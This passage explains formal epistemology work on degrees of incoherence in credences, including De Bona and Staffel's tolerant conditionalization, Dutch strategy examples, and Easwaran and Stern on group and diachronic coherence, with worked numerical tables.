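In the match example, the ranking of the two reasoners by incoherence holds on average but not in every case. The first reasoner's degree of incoherence will be 0.20 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7, which averages to 0.06, her current degree. The second reasoner's will be 0.10 either way. This weaker stability fits Babic's own comparison with expected utility, where we judge a choice by its average result over the possible outcomes.

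### Plans that add no further loss

De Bona and Staffel use the degree of incoherence to find out which updates are good, whereas Babic fixes an update rule and asks what it does to the degree of incoherence. They start from David Lewis's Dutch strategy argument for conditionalization. A Dutch strategy is a Dutch book spread over time, in which the bettor makes some bets now and others after the reasoner has learned something.

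Suppose a coherent reasoner has credence 0.4 in "A and B", 0.4 in "not-A and B", 0.8 in B and 0.2 in not-B. If she learns B, conditionalization divides 0.4 by 0.8 and gives her credence 0.5 in A, but she plans to adopt 0.4, the result without the division. A bettor sells her one ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 if A and B are both true, and another for 8 cents that pays 40 cents if B is false.

- If B is false, she has paid 48 cents and gets 40 back.
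- If B is true, the bettor buys a $1 ticket on A from her for 40 cents, her new price. Her ticket on "A and B" now pays out exactly when she has to pay out on A, so the two cancel.

She loses 8 cents in both cases. If she had planned to conditionalize, no such strategy would have worked.

This argument doesn't help an incoherent reasoner choose a plan, because a bettor can make her lose money whatever she plans. De Bona and Staffel instead compare how much she can lose. They limit each bet to a stake of $1, calculate the largest sure loss from her present credences and plans together, and subtract the largest sure loss from her present credences alone. They call the difference plan incoherence. It can't be negative, since the bettor can always ignore the plans. They want an updating plan to have zero plan incoherence, and they call this property tolerant conditionalization.

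In their example, Jane and Clara both have the incoherent credences from the start of this section: 0.4 in "A and B", 0.4 in "not-A and B", 0.9 in B and 0.1 in not-B. A bettor can take 10 cents from either of them by buying tickets on the first two propositions for 80 cents in total and selling a ticket on B for 90. If they learn B, Jane plans to have credence 0.5 in A, and Clara plans to have 0.3.

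Jane's plan gives the bettor nothing extra. Clara's raises her sure loss to 23 cents. To collect it, the bettor sells Clara 0.7 of a ticket on B for 63 cents and buys a ticket on "not-A and B" from her for 40 cents. If B is false, she has lost 23 cents. If B is true, the bettor also buys a ticket on A from her for 30 cents. She then gets 70 cents from her ticket on B and pays out $1 whether or not A is true, so she again loses 23 cents. Her plan incoherence is 0.13.

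### Which plans pass

De Bona and Staffel prove that a reasoner's plans have zero plan incoherence if and only if she could get them by conditionalizing one of the coherent credence functions nearest to her own. This way of updating is called tolerant conditionalization. If she is coherent, the nearest function is her own, so tolerant conditionalization is the same as ordinary conditionalization.

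If distance is the sum of the differences, several coherent functions tie as the nearest to Jane's credences. They all give B 0.9, and they split it between "A and B" and "not-A and B" in any way that gives each at least 0.4. She can therefore plan any credence in A from 4/9 to 5/9. Dividing by her credence in B gives 4/9, the bottom of this range, but she can't also use this method for not-A, because planning 4/9 for both would add another 10 cents to her sure loss.

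A conditional credence that obeys the ratio formula can also make someone more incoherent than one that breaks it. De Bona and Staffel change Jane's credence in not-B to 0.2 and give her a conditional credence of 4/9 in A given B, which is the ratio of her credence in A and B (0.4) to her credence in B (0.9). Her degree of incoherence is then about 0.144. A conditional credence of 0.5 would break the ratio formula but lower her degree of incoherence to 0.1. The nearest coherent functions would then give B a credence of 0.8, because 0.8 agrees with three of her other credences.

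Which plans pass also depends on how we measure incoherence. Suppose a reasoner has credences of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in three alternatives, exactly one of which is true, and plans how to revise them on learning that the third is false.

| Measure of incoherence | Plans for the first alternative with no added incoherence |
|---|---|
| Sure loss divided by the sum of her possible losses | 0.60 |
| Squared distance | 0.615 |
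| Sum of the differences | anything from 0.50 to 0.75 |

She gets the first row by dividing by the total and then conditionalizing. When we use this rate and the credences in the alternatives add up to more than 1, dividing by the total is therefore the only plan that adds no incoherence, although it looked like an arbitrary way to remove it. It is also the only such plan when the credences add up to less than 1 and we use the rate based on the bettor's possible losses.

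The second row lies within the range in the third. De Bona and Staffel prove that this is not a coincidence. When the credences are in a list of alternatives, there is always a plan that increases neither the sum of the differences nor the divergence derived from a given strictly proper, additive score.

The second row can also be justified by accuracy. De Bona and Staffel call a reasoner's plans stable if she could keep them and replace only her initial credences, so that her credences and plans together become coherent and more accurate in every world. Requiring only that no other plan be more accurate in every world isn't enough, because any coherent plan passes that test when the initial credences are held fixed. Jane's plan is stable by the Brier score. The coherent credences nearest to hers on the three alternatives are 0.433 for "A and B", 0.433 for "not-A and B" and 0.133 for not-B,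 and conditionalizing them gives 0.5. Clara's plan isn't stable, because no coherent credences that lead to 0.3 are more accurate than her present ones in every world.

### What happens to the degree of incoherence

A reasoner who follows plans that satisfy tolerant conditionalization becomes fully coherent after one update, because all her new credences come from a single coherent function. This happens even if she "learns" a logical truth and so acquires no evidence. Tolerant conditionalization then requires her to move to one of the nearest coherent functions.

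People who follow such plans therefore all have the same degree of incoherence after the update, so Babic's luck problem doesn't arise for them. But this also means we can't tell from their later credences who did better. Clara, too, would be coherent after learning B, with credences of 0.3 and 0.7. She differs from Jane in how well her new credences fit her old ones, which is what plan incoherence measures.

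This standard is demanding for a limited reasoner, who has to find the nearest coherent functions before she can tell which plans meet it. De Bona and Staffel say that they aren't offering advice people can follow directly, and they don't treat the property as a requirement. Someone like Joshua, who knows which of his credences is mistaken, should correct that one even if his plan then increases his sure loss.

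The account also describes an ideal way of learning that few people follow. Zhao and colleagues found in 2012 that people's credence in an event differed depending on whether they supposed that another event had happened or learned that it had.

### One update and many

The luck argument seems to conflict with the result of Seidenfeld and colleagues that an incoherent reasoner's rate of incoherence converges to zero if she keeps updating by Bayes' rule. One difference is that Seidenfeld and colleagues use the version of the rule that includes the division, without which the credences could not concentrate on the true value. If a coherent reasoner who considers every value of θ equally likely leaves the division out, the area under her curve is at most 1/11 after ten tosses, so her distance from coherence is at least 10/11, and it approaches 1 as the tosses continue.

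Their incoherence also differs in kind, because it comes from spreading credences over possibilities that mathematics rules out. In their example of the square inside a circle, the square's true share of the area is 2/π, or about 0.637. If the reasoner spreads her credences evenly over all shares from 0 to 1, her price for the share is 0.5 and her stake-based rate on it is 0.137.

If the first random point falls inside the square, her price rises to 2/3 and her rate falls to 0.030. If it falls outside (a probability of about 36%), her price drops to 1/3 and her rate more than doubles, to 0.303. Her expected rate after one point is 0.129, slightly less than her starting rate. After 100 points her rate will typically be around 0.04, and after 10,000 around 0.004. A single observation can therefore make her more incoherent, even though many observations will almost certainly make her less so.

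The long-run result also doesn't restore a stable ranking. Suppose a second reasoner initially leans towards high shares, with the curve 2θ, so her price is 2/3.

| Rate on the price of the quantity | Even spread | Leaning high |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.137 | 0.030 |
| After one point inside | 0.030 | 0.113 |
| After one point outside | 0.303 | 0.137 |

The reasoner who leans high is less incoherent at first, but becomes the more incoherent of the two after one point lands inside the square. Both reasoners use the full form of Bayes' rule and have credences that add up to 1, so this example violates comparative consistency without relying on Babic's controversial step. The order will keep changing forever as the proportion of points inside the square moves above and below 2/π, even while both rates shrink towards zero.

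For a mathematical constant, however, the rate is just the distance between the reasoner's price and the truth. Nobody expects one person's lead in accuracy over another to survive every piece of evidence, and there is no more reason to expect it of incoherence when the two are the same number. (For logical inductors the question doesn't arise, because their criterion prescribes no particular change of price on any day.)

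### Groups and people over time

A Dutch strategy exploits credences that one person has at different times. David Christensen pointed out in 1991 that a bettor can exploit two people's credences in the same way. In his example, a husband has credence 0.25 that it will rain, his wife has 0.5, and the couple share their money. With stakes of $4, the bettor bets on rain with him and against rain with her, and gains $1 from the couple whether or not it rains. Christensen thought that a couple can reasonably disagree about the rain, and concluded that Dutch strategies don't show that a person must keep her credences coherent over time.

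Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, argue for a more qualified answer: several people, or one person at several times, have reason to be coherent together when they share a goal and can coordinate their credences. If a couple are buying dinner together, and one buys a picnic for fine weather while the other buys a roast for a wet evening, they have wasted money by failing to agree. But their disagreement about the weather does no harm when they have nothing to decide.

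The accuracy argument also applies to groups. Two people with credences of 0.4 and 0.6 in the same statement are like the reasoner with credence 0.6 in both A and not-A. They would be more accurate in total if both had credence 0.5, whether or not the statement is true, and a bettor with $1 tickets can take 20 cents from them.

Often a group can't reach agreement because its members can't share what they know. Easwaran and Stern give the example of two mathematicians during the Cold War. One, in Berkeley, was confident that Hilbert's tenth problem had no solution if the Fibonacci numbers had a certain property, and the other, in Leningrad, was confident that they had it. Neither was very confident that the problem had no solution. A person who forgets what she learned last night is in a similar position relative to her earlier self. When this prevents full coherence, Easwaran and Stern say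 that the group should be as coherent as it can be. They use degrees of incoherence to make sense of this but don't choose a particular measure.

They add a second scale, the degree of unity, which measures how far a group's members share goals and can coordinate. The group's overall irrationality depends on both scales, so a large disagreement between strangers may matter less than a small one between colleagues. They don't propose a way to measure unity, so they can't combine the two scales.

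Coherence within one group can also conflict with coherence in another. Easwaran and Stern describe Angela, who is a chemist and the leader of a political party. Suppose her fellow chemists have credence 0.8 in some statement, her party has credence 0.5, and neither group will move. We can add the squared distances from agreement between Angela and each group, and between Angela's own credences at the two times.

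| Angela's credence in the lab and in the party | Total squared distance | Total of the differences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.50 | 0.045 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 and 0.60 | 0.015 | 0.30 |
| 0.65 and 0.65 | 0.0225 | 0.30 |

She does best by wavering a little between meetings if we measure incoherence by squared distance, but all three policies are equally good if we measure it by the sum of the differences. So whether degrees of incoherence can justify changing one's mind to suit the people one is with depends on the measure and on the assumption that all three relationships count equally.

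Being as coherent as possible can also be the wrong aim for a group that can't share information. Suppose two colleagues both have credence 0.5 in a statement, and one of them finds evidence that supports 0.9 but can't tell the other. If she ignored the evidence, the pair would still agree, but her expected Brier penalty given that evidence would be 0.25 instead of 0.09. Her colleague's would be 0.25 either way. Sharing the evidence would make them both accurate and keep them in agreement, but until she can do that, she does better to adopt 0.9 and leave the pair incoherent.
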